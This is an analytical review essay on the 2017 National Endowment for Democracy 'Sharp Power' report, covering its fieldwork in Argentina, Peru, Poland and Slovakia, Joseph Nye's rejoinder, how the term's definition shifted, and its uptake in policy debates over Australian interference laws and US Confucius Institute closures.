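# The National Endowment for Democracy's 2017 "Sharp Power" report and the spread of the term

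## What the 2017 report studied and what it found

In December 2017 the National Endowment for Democracy published *Sharp Power*, a study of Chinese and Russian influence in Argentina, Peru, Poland and Slovakia. Its researchers listed the two governments' activities in the media, universities, cultural life and think tanks of those countries. In the introduction, Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig argued that Western observers had misread this activity as "soft power". They proposed calling it "sharp power", meaning authoritarian influence abroad that works by manipulation, distraction and censorship. People still argue about whether the term picks out a distinct kind of power, whether only autocracies use it, whether the influence works, and whether surveillance technology belongs under it.

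The Endowment is a private US foundation, created in 1983 to support democracy abroad, and most of its money comes from Congress. At the time of the study, it made more than 1,700 grants a year to non-governmental groups in more than 90 countries. Its research centre, the International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum), ran the project. Walker was the Endowment's vice president for studies and analysis, and Ludwig was a research and conferences officer at the Forum. They write as advocates, warning that the powerful democracies will be abandoning their allies and neglecting their own security if they do not respond.

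The political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term "soft power" in 1990. It means getting others to do what you want through attraction and persuasion, as when a government's culture, ideals or policies make foreigners want to side with it. Hard power relies instead on payment or coercion, such as threatening to stop buying a neighbour's beef. Chinese leaders adopted Nye's term, and in October 2007 President Hu Jintao urged a Communist Party congress to strengthen culture as part of the country's soft power. Walker and Ludwig estimate that China spent tens of billions of dollars over the next decade on exchanges, cultural events, education and international media. Russia had launched the television network Russia Today, now RT, in the mid-2000s.

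Walker and Ludwig begin by noting that, despite all this spending, opinion polls did not show that people in democracies had come to like China or Russia any better. They conclude that popularity was not the main goal, so the polls do not prove that the money was wasted or that democracies have little to fear. They also describe an asymmetry of openness, in which the two governments close their own societies to outside influence while using the openness of democracies.

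### How the researchers worked

Three think tanks did the fieldwork. The Center for the Opening and Development of Latin America, in Buenos Aires, covered Argentina and Peru. The Institute of Public Affairs in Warsaw covered Poland, and the Institute for Public Affairs in Bratislava covered Slovakia. The Forum picked two regions where both China and Russia had invested significant resources, and chose four young democracies within them that were rated "Free" by Freedom House, a US organisation that grades countries on political freedom. A "Free" rating meant a score between 1 and 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

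In each country the researchers looked at media, academia, culture, and the think tank and policy community. They used four methods:

- collecting and analysing earlier work by local scholars, journalists and think tanks;
- interviewing analysts, journalists, academics, students and university administrators;
- surveying the themes that ran through print, online and social media;
- examining the topics of events and projects at cultural institutions, universities and research institutes.

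The lead researchers met in Washington in May 2016 and again in January 2017 to settle the scope and compare interim findings.

The four methods produce an inventory of activities. None of them can show whether readers or officials changed their minds, or whether a government changed a policy as a result. The researchers did not catalogue what the United States, Germany or any other democracy does in the same four sectors, so the inventory cannot show which techniques are peculiar to autocracies. Much of the testimony is also anonymous because, according to Walker and Ludwig, an expert who criticises the Chinese government may lose access to China.

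### Argentina and Peru

Juan Pablo Cardenal, a journalist who had been a China correspondent for a decade, wrote the chapters on Latin America. In Argentina he found Chinese state media buying space in the press. From March 2016 Grupo América, the country's second-largest media company, carried *China Watch* twice a month in five newspapers with a combined circulation of 150,000. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* supplied and paid for the four pages. In September 2015 *La Nación*, one of Argentina's two most influential papers, ran a sixteen-page supplement that China paid for. The paper had until then been critical of Beijing. Cardenal writes that criticism of China in the paper "seems less common than in the past", though he gives no count of critical articles.

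His own notes include one case that counts against the suspicion, in which paying for a supplement did not get the advertiser a friendly editorial page. *La Nación* ran a Russian state supplement 49 times between 2013 and 2015. From January 2014 to early 2017, the paper also published five editorials and twenty opinion articles on Russia's annexation of Crimea, all disapproving.

In Peru the Chinese government worked mainly through state media. *El Peruano*, the official newspaper, with a circulation of about 15,000, ran paid China specials three times from 2012 onwards. In September 2016 the public broadcaster TV Peru signed a cooperation agreement with China's state television network, now known as CGTN. Within weeks TV Peru showed twelve documentaries about China in prime time over six consecutive days, while Lima was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. CGTN had produced eleven of the twelve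 alone.

Argentina's public television platform had carried RT's Spanish channel since October 2014. In 2016 the new government of Mauricio Macri announced that it would end the arrangement, but reversed the decision within weeks. Cardenal could not establish exactly why, but government sources told him that Moscow had threatened to stop importing Argentine beef and to withdraw a multibillion-dollar loan. If they were right, traditional hard power kept RT on the air. The number of viewers is unclear. The platform's signal reached 33 to 35 million Argentines, but so few households had receivers that the potential audience was closer to 3.5 million.

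Chinese institutions also paid for journalists to travel. President Xi Jinping promised in 2016 to train 500 Latin American journalists within five years, and Cardenal describes these trainings as free public-relations trips. Those for Peruvian journalists lasted from six days to four weeks. Participants toured companies, universities and state media, and their hosts avoided the subjects of Tibet and the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. One Peruvian journalist, who had expected an oppressed society, told Cardenal about seeing "a lot of happy people walking on the streets". The trips did not persuade everyone, and an Argentine academic said that visitors with a solid grounding in Chinese affairs are harder to sway than those without one.

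Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that the Chinese government backs and usually houses inside foreign universities, operated in all four countries: two in Argentina, four in Peru, five in Poland and two in Slovakia. The two Argentine hosts are public universities and cover half of the institutes' budgets, so Argentine taxpayers help pay for China's cultural diplomacy. Walker and Ludwig report the same split for at least one host in Peru. The terms were different at the Pontifical Catholic University in Lima where, according to Cardenal, the institutes' headquarters in Beijing paid $100,000 at the start and contributes each year towards Chinese staff, teaching materials and cultural events, while the university mainly provides a building.

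Most of this is publicity, some of it poorly labelled. A smaller group of cases involves pushing rivals aside, and these fit Walker and Ludwig's description much better. Until 2013, Taiwanese residents of Buenos Aires organised the city's Chinese New Year festival and deliberately flew neither Chinese nor Taiwanese flags. A company with close links to the Chinese embassy then took over the festival, Chinese firms sponsored it, and People's Republic flags went up. Members of Shen Yun, a dance company with ties to the Falun Gong spiritual movement that Beijing persecutes, told Cardenal that the embassy had tried at least three times to stop their performances in Argentina. When a Peruvian congressman criticised the nature of China's regime, the Chinese ambassador visited him and told him not to interfere in China's internal affairs.

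### Poland and Slovakia

Few Poles watch or read Russian state media. In *Exploiting Political Polarization in Poland*, the report's fourth chapter, Jacek Kucharczyk judges RT's Polish audience to be minuscule. The Polish Facebook page of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, had about 12,500 likes, compared with 450,000 for the liberal daily *Gazeta Wyborcza*. Public suspicion is so strong that opponents can discredit someone for giving an interview to a Russian outlet.

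Russian stories therefore reach Poles through websites that republish material from RT or Sputnik but disclose no connection with Russia. Readers who would distrust a Russian source see the story in a Polish one. Kucharczyk considers Kresy the most successful of these sites. It began in 2008 as a portal about Polish heritage in lands that now belong to Belarus, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine. It turned to news during the Ukrainian protests of 2013 and 2014 and later gathered almost 100,000 Facebook followers. A Polish member of parliament who owns a brewery finances it. Kucharczyk's case against Kresy is that its content matches Russian content, but he does not show that Russia pays for it or directs it. Evidence of payment is generally rare. One of the few firmly established cases he can cite is a transfer of almost €21,000 in 2013, through a British company, to a pro-Russian think tank.

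Kucharczyk identifies four stories that Russian propaganda uses in Poland. One sets traditional values against a decadent West, and another plays on fear of Muslim migrants. A third revives the wartime massacre of Poles by Ukrainian nationalists in Volhynia to weaken Polish support for Ukraine. The fourth concerns the 2010 air crash at Smolensk that killed President Lech Kaczyński. His argument is strained here, because conspiracy theorists accuse Russia of murder, and he grants that their theories most likely began in Poland. He includes them because they divide Poles and make Poland look unreliable to its allies, which suits Moscow. That may be so, but if stories hostile to Russia count as Russian propaganda along with friendly ones, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a divisive story was not Russian.

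He found much less on China. Chinese media had a limited presence in Poland, the mainstream press covered China almost entirely in terms of trade, and hardly anyone saw the country as a threat.

The Slovak chapter, by Grigorij Mesežnikov and Gabriela Pleschová, gives the most pointed example of a Confucius Institute acting politically. Walker and Ludwig recount that the Slovak president Andrej Kiska met the Dalai Lama in 2016, which the Chinese government loudly criticized. Shortly afterwards, the Confucius Institute at the Slovak University of Technology and the Chinese embassy sponsored an exhibition titled "A Chinese Story: Chinese Tibet". Russian activity in Slovakia drew on a shared Slavic identity. The Russian embassy paid for lecture tours by historians and political scientists who supported the Russian government's positions. It sought to have them hosted by Slovak universities and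 high schools, whose good local reputations gave the speakers credibility.

### Two strategies and five recommendations

Walker and Ludwig use the four countries to contrast the two governments. China, which has more money, wants to look either harmless or successful and to keep critics quiet. It invests, cultivates influential people, and presents its growth as proof that a country can prosper without democratic institutions. It does not necessarily expect others to copy its system, and it deals with governing elites of any ideology. Russia has fewer resources and a more difficult history with many of its targets, so it concentrates on making democracies look worse. In Poland and Slovakia, it encouraged existing opposition to the European Union and NATO.

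The contrast holds up reasonably well in Central Europe but less well in Latin America. Cardenal describes Russian ballet and circus tours, scholarships, and the launch of Peru's first home-built satellite, all of which look like attempts to improve Russia's own image. In Argentina, he thinks Moscow's goal is to look like a modern, preeminent power.

Walker and Ludwig make five recommendations:

1. Address the shortage of information. Civil society groups should build independent expertise on China and Russia and bring it to a wide public.
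2. Unmask the influence. Researchers and journalists should expose state projects that pose as commercial media or grassroots associations.
3. Inoculate democratic societies. Independent media and civil society need support, and groups that work with Chinese or Russian state bodies should adopt voluntary standards of conduct.
4. Reaffirm democratic values. Political leaders should speak out for them clearly and consistently.
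5. Reconceptualise soft power. Journalists and analysts should stop using the term for authoritarian influence.

The fieldwork directly supports the first two proposals. Specialists on China were scarce in all four countries, and in Argentina and Poland the researchers found organisations whose links to a foreign state were hard to see. The proposal to change the vocabulary needs different evidence, about how the influence works on people.

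### How well the evidence fits the thesis

Walker and Ludwig concede that nobody can assess foreign influence "in isolation from the genuinely domestic dynamics of democratic societies". This is a large difficulty in the case of Poland. Kucharczyk reports that most analysts would attribute the country's polarisation and democratic decline to domestic factors, and he dates the sharpest deterioration from the Law and Justice party's victory in the 2015 elections. The Catholic Church and Polish right-wing parties were promoting traditional values independently. He claims that Russian propaganda can amplify such themes, which is plausible, but he cannot say by how much.

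The polls he cites suggest that Moscow had little success in Poland. In April 2017, 88 percent of Poles supported membership of the European Union and 82 percent supported membership of NATO, both record highs. The share with an unfavourable view of Russia rose from 54 percent in 2013 to 80 percent in 2015 and was still 69 percent in 2017. Support for the West might have been even higher without the propaganda, but an inventory of that propaganda cannot show whether it would have been.

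Cardenal acknowledges that some Chinese efforts achieved little. China and its Latin American partners designated 2016 a year of cultural exchange, with more than a hundred planned activities, but coverage in the Latin American media was mostly scarce. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, could not get the main Peruvian outlets to take its service even for free. Cardenal argues that the cultural year was meant for political elites, not the general public. He has some evidence that elites responded. A colleague of Argentine politicians who had toured China at its expense said that they "returned hypnotized". But this is one person's account of other people's enthusiasm, and Argentine politicians had stronger reasons to be friendly. Macri came to office promising to review his predecessor's Chinese contracts, then found that cancelling two dams would also cost Argentina a $2.1 billion loan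 for its railways, because the agreements contained cross-default clauses. That could change a government's mind without any manipulation or charm.

Walker and Ludwig maintain that authoritarian influence is "not principally about attraction or even persuasion", but Cardenal, whose fieldwork covers two of the four countries, writes that Beijing has its own version of soft power, which works "through co-optation and persuasion". He calls Chinese money in Peru "a powerful force of attraction". The disagreement is only partial, since "principally" allows for some attraction and persuasion, and Cardenal says at one point that China's purpose in Argentina is to influence Argentine society, if not to manipulate it. Still, much of what he describes is people admiring China's growth, enjoying its hospitality and hoping to do business there, which is close to what Nye meant by attraction.

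Kucharczyk also sets out to analyse "authoritarian forms of soft power". He accepts that some of what he found, such as an annual Russian film festival backed by both culture ministries, is a normal initiative that any country might undertake. The editors acknowledge the mismatch in terms in a note to Cardenal's chapters, which says that the country researchers, including Mesežnikov and Pleschová, "generally use the broader term 'soft power'". The Forum had asked them to inventory and analyse methods of influence, and the editors say the concept of sharp power grew out of comparing the findings. The term therefore came after the fieldwork, and the researchers had not set out to test whether the target audiences were being attracted, persuaded or deceived.

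## Whether sharp power is a distinct kind of power

Walker (2016), in *The Hijacking of “Soft Power”*, made most of the argument for a new term four months before the country researchers first met in Washington, though he did not yet use the phrase "sharp power". He wrote that authoritarian governments were practising "a more malign mirror image of soft power", copying the independent institutions that make democracies attractive and using the copies to hold democracy back. One of his examples is the United Nations Human Rights Council. Forty-seven non-governmental organisations from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau had permission to attend its meetings, and Reuters found that at least 34 of them answered to the Chinese government or Communist Party, or were headed by a current or retired official. Similarly, Azerbaijan's government brought in friendly foreign observers to praise its manipulated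 2013 presidential election.

### The case for a new name

Walker begins with Western governments' mistaken expectation that China and Russia would liberalise if drawn into the world economy and its institutions after the Cold War. Integration instead gave both countries access to the airwaves, campuses and conference halls of the democracies. This produced the asymmetry of openness. RT and China's state broadcaster could use dozens of cable and satellite systems in the United States and elsewhere, while authoritarian governments harassed or even jailed foreign correspondents and manipulated their visas.

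In the National Endowment for Democracy's report, Walker and Ludwig also infer how the Russian and Chinese governments act abroad from how they act at home. Both governments censor the press, supervise universities and absorb independent groups in their own countries, and Walker and Ludwig ask, "Why should we view their outward-facing activities so differently?" They expect Beijing to teach foreign publishers and professors which subjects to avoid until they censor themselves, much as it does with Chinese internet companies.

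Finally, the soft power label gave Western analysts no reason for alarm, whatever the evidence showed. Walker and Ludwig introduced the term "sharp power" in *The Meaning of Sharp Power*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 November 2017. The article traced the complacency of democracies to "their reliance on the soft power paradigm". An analyst who assumes that Beijing wants to be liked will be reassured by its poor poll ratings, and won't worry about good ones either, because a country's growing popularity does its admirers no obvious harm.

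Walker summarized this case in a February 2018 column that the Taipei Times (2018) reprinted. He argued that because China and Russia do not rely chiefly on hard power and are bad at generating soft power, some other kind of power must explain their growing influence abroad.

An obvious objection is that China and Russia want soft power and have failed to get it. Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2018), in *Forget Hearts and Minds*, answer that it would be strange for the two governments to waste growing sums year after year without changing course. This answer is weak because governments often keep funding programmes that do not work, and they can do so more easily where no free press or opposition questions the budget, as Walker says is the case in China and Russia.

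Walker's other steps also establish less than he needs. The asymmetry of openness is a fair complaint about reciprocity, but a government can exploit it without deceiving or silencing anyone, for instance by buying a clearly labelled newspaper supplement. Censorship at home is a good reason to look for censorship abroad, but it doesn't show whether a particular exchange programme or film festival involves any. Walker himself had written in 2016 that Beijing and Moscow "cannot impose censorship in the same way" outside their borders and have to use other techniques.

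### Nye's reply

Nye answered in January 2018 with an article and a newspaper column. In the article, *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, he accepts that the challenge from China and Russia is real, but calls sharp power "a new term that describes an old threat". In the 1980s the KGB spread the rumour that American government experiments had produced AIDS, starting with an anonymous letter to a small newspaper in New Delhi. Nye sees the same technique in "Pizzagate", the false 2016 story about child abuse in a Washington restaurant. The speed and low cost of spreading a lie were new.

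Nye also fits sharp power into his existing scheme, defining it as "the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes" and classing it as a type of hard power. In his example, a robber who demands your wallet at gunpoint is using hard power, because what you think does not matter. Someone who persuades you to hand it over freely is using soft power, because everything depends on what you think. All persuasion involves some selective framing, so Nye counts it as coercion only when it becomes deception and the other person can no longer choose freely. He is a little more cautious in the column carried by Asia Times, where only "extreme deception" can be coercive.

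Nye classes open state messaging as soft power and covert or deceptive messaging as sharp power. He applies the term sharp power to two operations by his own country: the United States' secret funding of anticommunist parties in the Italian election of 1948, and the CIA's covert support for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anticommunist intellectuals. These cases count against Walker and Ludwig's inference, because in both a government with a free press at home used covert methods abroad.

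Nye's classification also has a difficulty, because it has no clear place for deception. A swindler who collects money for a nonexistent hospital neither threatens the donor nor pays him. The donor gives willingly, as in Nye's account of soft power, but gives because of a lie. Calling this coercion stretches the word, and it seems more natural to call deception a third way of getting what you want. Walker and Ludwig would then be right that something lies between hard and soft power, but this would not show that it is peculiar to autocracies.

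Much of Nye's article is advice to democracies. He tells them not to launch large programmes of covert information warfare, because these would soon be discovered and democracies would lose the trust on which their soft power depends. He makes an exception for tactical use on the battlefield, as in the war against the Islamic State. He also warns against shutting out legitimate Chinese and Russian programmes, because openness is part of what makes democracies attractive and exchanges can help two countries that both want to avoid a conflict. He recommends that journalists, academics, companies and governments expose sharp power. Walker and Ludwig had also recommended exposure, among other measures, and had not proposed covert imitation, so the two sides are closer on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests.

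Nye (2021) kept to this approach in *Soft power*, which looks back at the concept after three decades and uses sharp power to illustrate a discussion of coercion and voluntarism.

### How the definition changed

In 2017 Walker and Ludwig defined sharp power largely through a metaphor. They called it "sharp" because it could "pierce, penetrate, or perforate" a target country's information environment. They added that it worked by manipulation and distraction, deepened existing divisions, and was hard to detect, so a democracy would notice the problem late.

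Walker's February column was partly a response to Nye. He objected that "information warfare", Nye's shorthand, was too narrow because it left out much of what China did in Latin America and Russia did in Central Europe. He is right, since a free trip to China for a Peruvian journalist is not warfare. But if the trip involves no deception either, Nye would call it soft power, and Walker needed to say what else made it sharp.

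Walker (2018) gives a fuller answer in *What Is “Sharp Power”?*, published that July. He describes sharp power as an approach that typically involves censorship, or manipulation that weakens independent institutions. He opens with the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which announced a deal with a Chinese state-backed media group in April 2014. To get access to Chinese audiences, its managers agreed to remove from their Mandarin service, in Australia and overseas, news and current affairs that Beijing disliked. The corporation's journalists objected, and within a year new executives restored the news. In August 2017 Cambridge University Press removed about 300 articles from the Chinese website of *The China Quarterly* after a Chinese regulator threatened to block all its journals. It reversed the decision when academics protested.

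The examples are much better than the metaphor suggests, and deception plays little part in them. The Australian managers made a bargain, and the Cambridge publishers gave in to a threat. Nye counts both inducements and threats as hard power, and he lists a similar case, China's threat to limit an Australian publisher's access to its market, among "exercises of economic hard power".

Walker and Nye are partly arguing about how broadly to define hard power. Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig write that hard power "derives from military might", and that the influence they describe is not hard because "military force is not really in play". Under that definition, a great deal of state behaviour falls between hard and soft power and needs a name. Nye has always counted payment and economic threats as hard power, which leaves much less in between. Walker had also used the broader definition in February,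 when he put "raw economic coercion" under hard power. His statement in July that sharp power is "neither really soft nor hard" is more convincing for covert radio stations than for a regulator's ultimatum.

The emphasis on censorship lasted. In September 2018 Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig proposed measuring sharp power by collecting instances of censorship and manipulation rather than by opinion polls. In January 2020 they wrote in *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power* of authoritarians reaching across borders "to censor and manipulate public discourse", this time through technology.

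By April 2026 Walker was defining sharp power by its effects. In Democracy Paradox's *Christopher Walker revisits sharp power* (2026), a podcast interview, he said he and his colleagues had found that the effect of Chinese and Russian influence was often to "monopolize ideas, suppress alternative narratives, and exploit partner institutions". The same list appears in the 2017 report, but as a description of what the Chinese government is determined to do. Walker now says the idea grew out of looking at effects, although the 2017 study mostly recorded activities.

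### A state broadcaster and a Confucius Institute

Nye accepts open broadcasts by RT or the Chinese news agency Xinhua as soft power, even when the message is unwelcome. He objects when China Radio International, the state radio network, covertly backs 33 stations in 14 countries, because listeners do not know who is behind the broadcasts. His test of openness is easier to apply to a message's source than to its content, because a broadcaster can disclose its owner and still deceive its viewers. RT is openly Russian, yet in the same article Nye lists it with paid trolls and botnets among the means that Russian intelligence used to disrupt the news during the 2016 American election.

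Walker looks at who controls what a broadcaster may report. In 2016 he distinguished RT and China's CCTV from the BBC and Deutsche Welle because editors at RT and CCTV ultimately answer to political leaders. CCTV might mention Tibet or the Tiananmen massacre, but not in a dispassionate or critical way. In a similar comparison in 2026, he argued that Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, exert soft power because they bring a wider range of voices to countries that do not allow one. CGTN, CCTV's international successor, stays within limits that the Chinese leadership sets.

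Nye agrees that independence matters, and says the BBC has enough of it to remain a credible instrument of soft power. But a broadcaster can lack independence without silencing anyone. A viewer in Lima or Warsaw who finds CGTN one-sided can change the channel. If sharp power is defined by its effects, an openly labelled broadcaster becomes sharp only where it crowds out the alternatives. Walker believes this has happened in Chinese-language media outside China. He told Democracy Paradox that the Communist Party has been highly effective at marginalising critical voices there. That is a serious charge, but it concerns one audience and does not apply to every state channel that a party controls.

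Nye argues that government funding does not prove that a Confucius Institute exercises sharp power. He thinks it does so when it "tries to infringe on academic freedom", which he says some have done. Walker objects to how the institutes are set up. Germany's Goethe-Institut and France's Alliance Française also teach a language with government support, but they are almost always separate from the universities they work with, while Confucius Institutes operate inside them. According to Walker, the Chinese side insisted on this and on applying Chinese regulations and law in the host countries. The contracts are generally confidential, so outsiders struggle to learn how much money a university receives or who controls the teaching.

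Some incidents count as sharp power by either Nye's or Walker's standard. At a university in Braga, Portugal, representatives of the Confucius Institute tore pages relating to Taiwan out of the programme of a European Association for Chinese Studies event. Nobody was deceived, but the incident is still sharp under Nye's rule for Confucius Institutes, which is about suppression and does not follow from his account of sharp power as deception. Nye also says that exchange programmes can become sharp when a government manipulates visas to restrain criticism. In practice he uses two tests, deception and suppression, and the second is close to Walker's.

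Nye and Walker still differ on how much evidence to require. Nye would call an institute sharp power only after an infringement. Walker can reply that self-censorship leaves little trace, since a lecture on Tibet that nobody dares to propose never appears in a list of cancelled events. This is a good reason for universities to demand published contracts and keep control of appointments, but a poor reason to call every institute sharp power, because an institute can have the opportunity to apply pressure inside a university without having had any effect. For example, the institute and the embassy openly sponsored the "Chinese Tibet" exhibition in Slovakia, which makes it soft power by Nye's test unless somebody used the partnership to keep other views of Tibet off the campus.

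### Whether only rivals have sharp power

Justin Kempf, who hosts *Democracy Paradox*, worried that lazy use of the terms could mean "everything a democracy does gets described as soft power" and everything an authoritarian government does gets described as sharp power. He asked Walker whether democracies already use sharp power. Walker said it was best to consider the effects of the engagement and how a government exercises its power. He thought some people in democracies might be tempted to sideline voices, which he called "deeply inadvisable", but he did not name a democracy that had done so.

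Kempf gave an example from the Second World War, when Sefton Delmer, who helped design British propaganda, produced radio broadcasts meant to manipulate German listeners. Kempf asked whether democracies should now be more aggressive or hold firm to their values, and Walker answered "both". He did not say whether Delmer's broadcasts were sharp power, though they clearly were by Nye's test.

Chinese officials had rejected the term much earlier. At a press conference in March 2018, Wang Guoqing, spokesman for the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body, said the West had invented it to vilify China. He called the accusations "filled with prejudice, discrimination, and hostility". Wang was attacking the motives of those who use the term, and even if he was right about them, their motives would not explain the covert radio stations. *What Sharp Power?*, a USC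 Center on Public Diplomacy essay that quotes him, rejects the term for better reasons. It cites Walker and Ludwig's statement that the political systems of China and Russia "invariably and fundamentally color their efforts", and concludes that the label depends on who acts and not on how. This is a fair reading of the 2017 text, which makes "authoritarian" part of the concept, so that by definition democracies cannot use sharp power, whatever they do.

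The essay's alternative is "unsmart power". Nye and others use "smart power" for a skilful combination of hard and soft power. The essay argues that China has combined them badly, so that pressure spoils its attempts to attract, and that this mistake needs no new category. Some of the record fits this argument. Kempf recalled that Chinese diplomacy towards Australia and other countries often seemed like hitting people over the head with a stick, which is not stealthy. But clumsiness cannot explain the cases that went well for Beijing, such as when the Australian broadcaster dropped its Mandarin news. The takeover of the Chinese New Year festival in Buenos Aires from its Taiwanese organisers also suggests one answer to the essay's question of how such a celebration could serve a hostile purpose.

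However, the essay misrepresents Nye. He wrote that democracies must make sure Confucius Institutes do not slip into sharp power. The essay quotes only the end of the sentence, so he appears to be saying that they do not.

Eric Li, a venture capitalist and political scientist in Shanghai, makes a broader charge of double standards. In *The Rise and Fall of Soft Power*, which never mentions sharp power, Li (2018) argues that Western soft power always rested on hard power. He also argues that the West cheered when Facebook and Google spread revolution in Cairo and Kyiv but was less happy when Russia used the same means to subvert Western politics. This comparison is a problem for anyone who opposes all foreign influence online, but not for Nye, who objects to fake accounts and paid trolls and would also object to them if they were American.

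### What a definition by effects can answer

Defining sharp power by its effects answers the charge that the term is just a new label, provided that people apply the definition to every government. A democracy that pressed a foreign university to cancel a speaker, for example, would be using sharp power. The definition also answers the claim that China is merely bad at soft power, because getting articles removed is different from becoming popular.

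Walker's answer may be too kind to democracies in one respect. The Congress for Cultural Freedom fails Nye's test because the CIA hid its support. Someone who judged it only by its effects could defend it for giving more intellectuals a platform, much as Walker defends Radio Free Asia for widening debate. Walker also mentions how a government exercises power, and he would have to rely on that part of his answer to condemn such secret funding.

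Nye's two main objections still hold. Governments silenced critics abroad long before 2017, so defining sharp power by its effects does not make the threat new. Walker can claim at most that the opportunities are new, and he does argue that autocracies had far fewer chances to act inside democracies during the Cold War. The definition also does not show that sharp power is a separate kind of power alongside hard and soft power, because Nye's terms describe the means a government uses. A government can silence a publisher with a threat, a payment or a forged letter. Defined by its effects, "sharp power" names the damage to free debate, which may come from hard power, deception or both.

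The definition also fits China better than Russia. Russian stories on Polish websites add to the views in circulation, and they can spread without anyone removing other articles. Walker can count them as sharp power only by calling them manipulative. He then needs a way to tell a manipulative story from a merely partisan one, and if he asks whether the publisher hides the source or lies about the facts, he is using Nye's test.

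## How the term entered policy debate, and whether the influence works

The Endowment launched *Sharp Power* on 6 December 2017, and eight days later The Economist ran two articles with the term in their headlines. One described how China mutes criticism abroad, and the other advised the West on how to respond. Democracy Digest's *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* summarises the advice: counter-intelligence, the law and independent media are the best protection against subversion, but the West should also make room for China's ambition.

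The Economist adopted the term but changed its meaning. Nye's column in Asia Times quotes the magazine's definition, "subversion, bullying and pressure, which combine to promote self-censorship". This is closer to the account Walker gave the following July than to his and Ludwig's metaphor of piercing and penetrating. Both headlines mentioned only China, although half of the original study was about Russia.

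Le Figaro, the Los Angeles Times and The Guardian published pieces on Chinese influence within six weeks of the launch, though none of their headlines used the new term. By July 2018, a Financial Times headline referred to "Russian and Chinese sharp power" without putting the term in quotation marks. These articles appear on the National Endowment for Democracy's list of press coverage. The list is better evidence of attention than of agreement, since at least four of its 26 entries are by Walker and his co-authors and two are Nye's replies.

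Some specialists rejected the term immediately. *On so-called "Sharp Power"* (2017), a public diplomacy blog post dated 27 December, called The Economist "mistaken to accept so readily" a term the post considered unnecessary. It argued that soft power had never been benign by definition, because culture and values often cause resentment and conflict. That argument is fair for an unwelcome film or exhibition, but it does not cover a regulator's threat to block a publisher's journals, which has nothing to do with a culture's appeal.

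The Endowment helped promote the term in legislatures. Its president, Carl Gershman, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the 2017 report "really coined the term", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He described sharp power as governments using information "to penetrate and manipulate other societies", a definition that would also fit democratic governments that do this. The Endowment's list includes a 14 June 2018 hearing of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee on democracy promotion, but a witness's use of the term does not show that legislators adopted it.

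Military colleges also took up the term. The US Army's Command and General Staff College downloaded the September 2018 article by Walker and colleagues in January 2021 and made its own registered copy. At the Canadian Forces College, Williamson (2018) titled a student paper *Nothing Soft About China's Sharp Power*.

### Australia's interference laws

Australia shows why the spread of the term is poor evidence of influence on policy. In *Protecting Australia from foreign interference*, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull announced new laws against foreign interference on 5 December 2017, the day before the Endowment launched its report. The government introduced the main bill on 7 December, both houses had passed it by 28 June 2018, and it received assent the next day, according to the bill history in the Parliament of Australia's *National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign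 Interference) Bill 2018* (2018).

The government must have drafted the bill before the Endowment's report came out. infonews.ca's *Australia bans covert foreign interference in politics* cites Australian media reports that the legislation grew out of a classified study Turnbull had commissioned in 2016. That study reportedly found that the Chinese Communist Party had tried for a decade to influence Australian policy and gain access to every level of government. At most, the Endowment's report could have affected the six months of parliamentary debate.

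Walker describes influence in the other direction. He told Democracy Paradox in 2026 that Australia was "arguably at the front end of this challenge" and that events there had informed much of his and his colleagues' research.

Turnbull's announcement did not use the term, but his laws made a distinction much like Nye's. A person who covertly acted for a foreign power against the national interest could be guilty of a serious crime, while someone who worked for a foreign entity to influence politics would have to declare it. The Australian legal magazine LSJ warned that the new espionage, secrecy and sabotage offences relied on broad definitions with few exemptions, and might conflict with the constitution's implied freedom of expression. Nye's warning about overreaction therefore applies even to a law that targets covert conduct.

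### The closure of American Confucius Institutes

The number of Confucius Institutes at US universities and colleges fell from about 100 in 2019 to fewer than five in July 2023. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed the universities that had closed theirs. *With Nearly All U.S. Confucius Institutes Closed* (2023) reports responses from 74 institutions, 84 percent of those surveyed.

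The possible loss of federal funding was the main reason for the closures. Forty-five of the 74 respondents said it had contributed "to a great extent", and another eleven said "to some extent". In 2018 Congress restricted Defense Department support for Chinese-language programmes at universities with an institute, and a second law extended the restriction to all of the department's funding. Some universities told GAO that they received between $125,000 and $250,000 to support their institute, while the department offered more than $400,000 for language training. Thirteen universities applied for waivers under the first law, but the department had granted none by July 2023. Forty-four respondents said that pressure from federal or state politicians had also contributed to at least some extent.

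Few universities said they had closed an institute because of what it had done on campus. Fifty-one said they had not been at all concerned about undue Chinese influence, while 22 had been slightly or somewhat concerned. Almost all reported that Chinese staff had no decision-making authority, and 67 said their own departments fully controlled the institute's language courses. These universities had chosen to host the institutes, so their answers are hardly impartial. The FBI had less reason to defend them, but its officials told GAO they had not found enough evidence of crime or malign influence to treat the institutes as a national security priority.

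The Endowment's report came before the first law and could have contributed to it, but according to GAO, people had been raising concerns about the institutes' links to the Chinese government since the first American one opened in 2004. The closures are strong evidence that Congress could make the institutes too expensive to keep, but weak evidence that the institutes were censoring anyone or that a new term persuaded universities to act.

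### What changes opinions and coverage

Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig wrote in August 2018 that sharp power was "so effective" because democratic institutions are open to the outside world, according to Democracy Digest's *How democracies can counter authoritarian sharp power*. Nye had written that January that China's multibillion-dollar spending on soft power had recently met a backlash in democracies. Neither side had much experimental evidence at the time.

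Daniel Mattingly, Trevor Incerti and colleagues later tested Chinese and American government videos on more than 6,000 people in 19 countries, and published the results in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025). Participants watched two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature films. In *Chinese State Media Abroad*, Mazzocco (2023) reports that 16 percent of those who saw the nature films preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 54 percent of those who saw the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by eight percentage points, from a much higher starting level.

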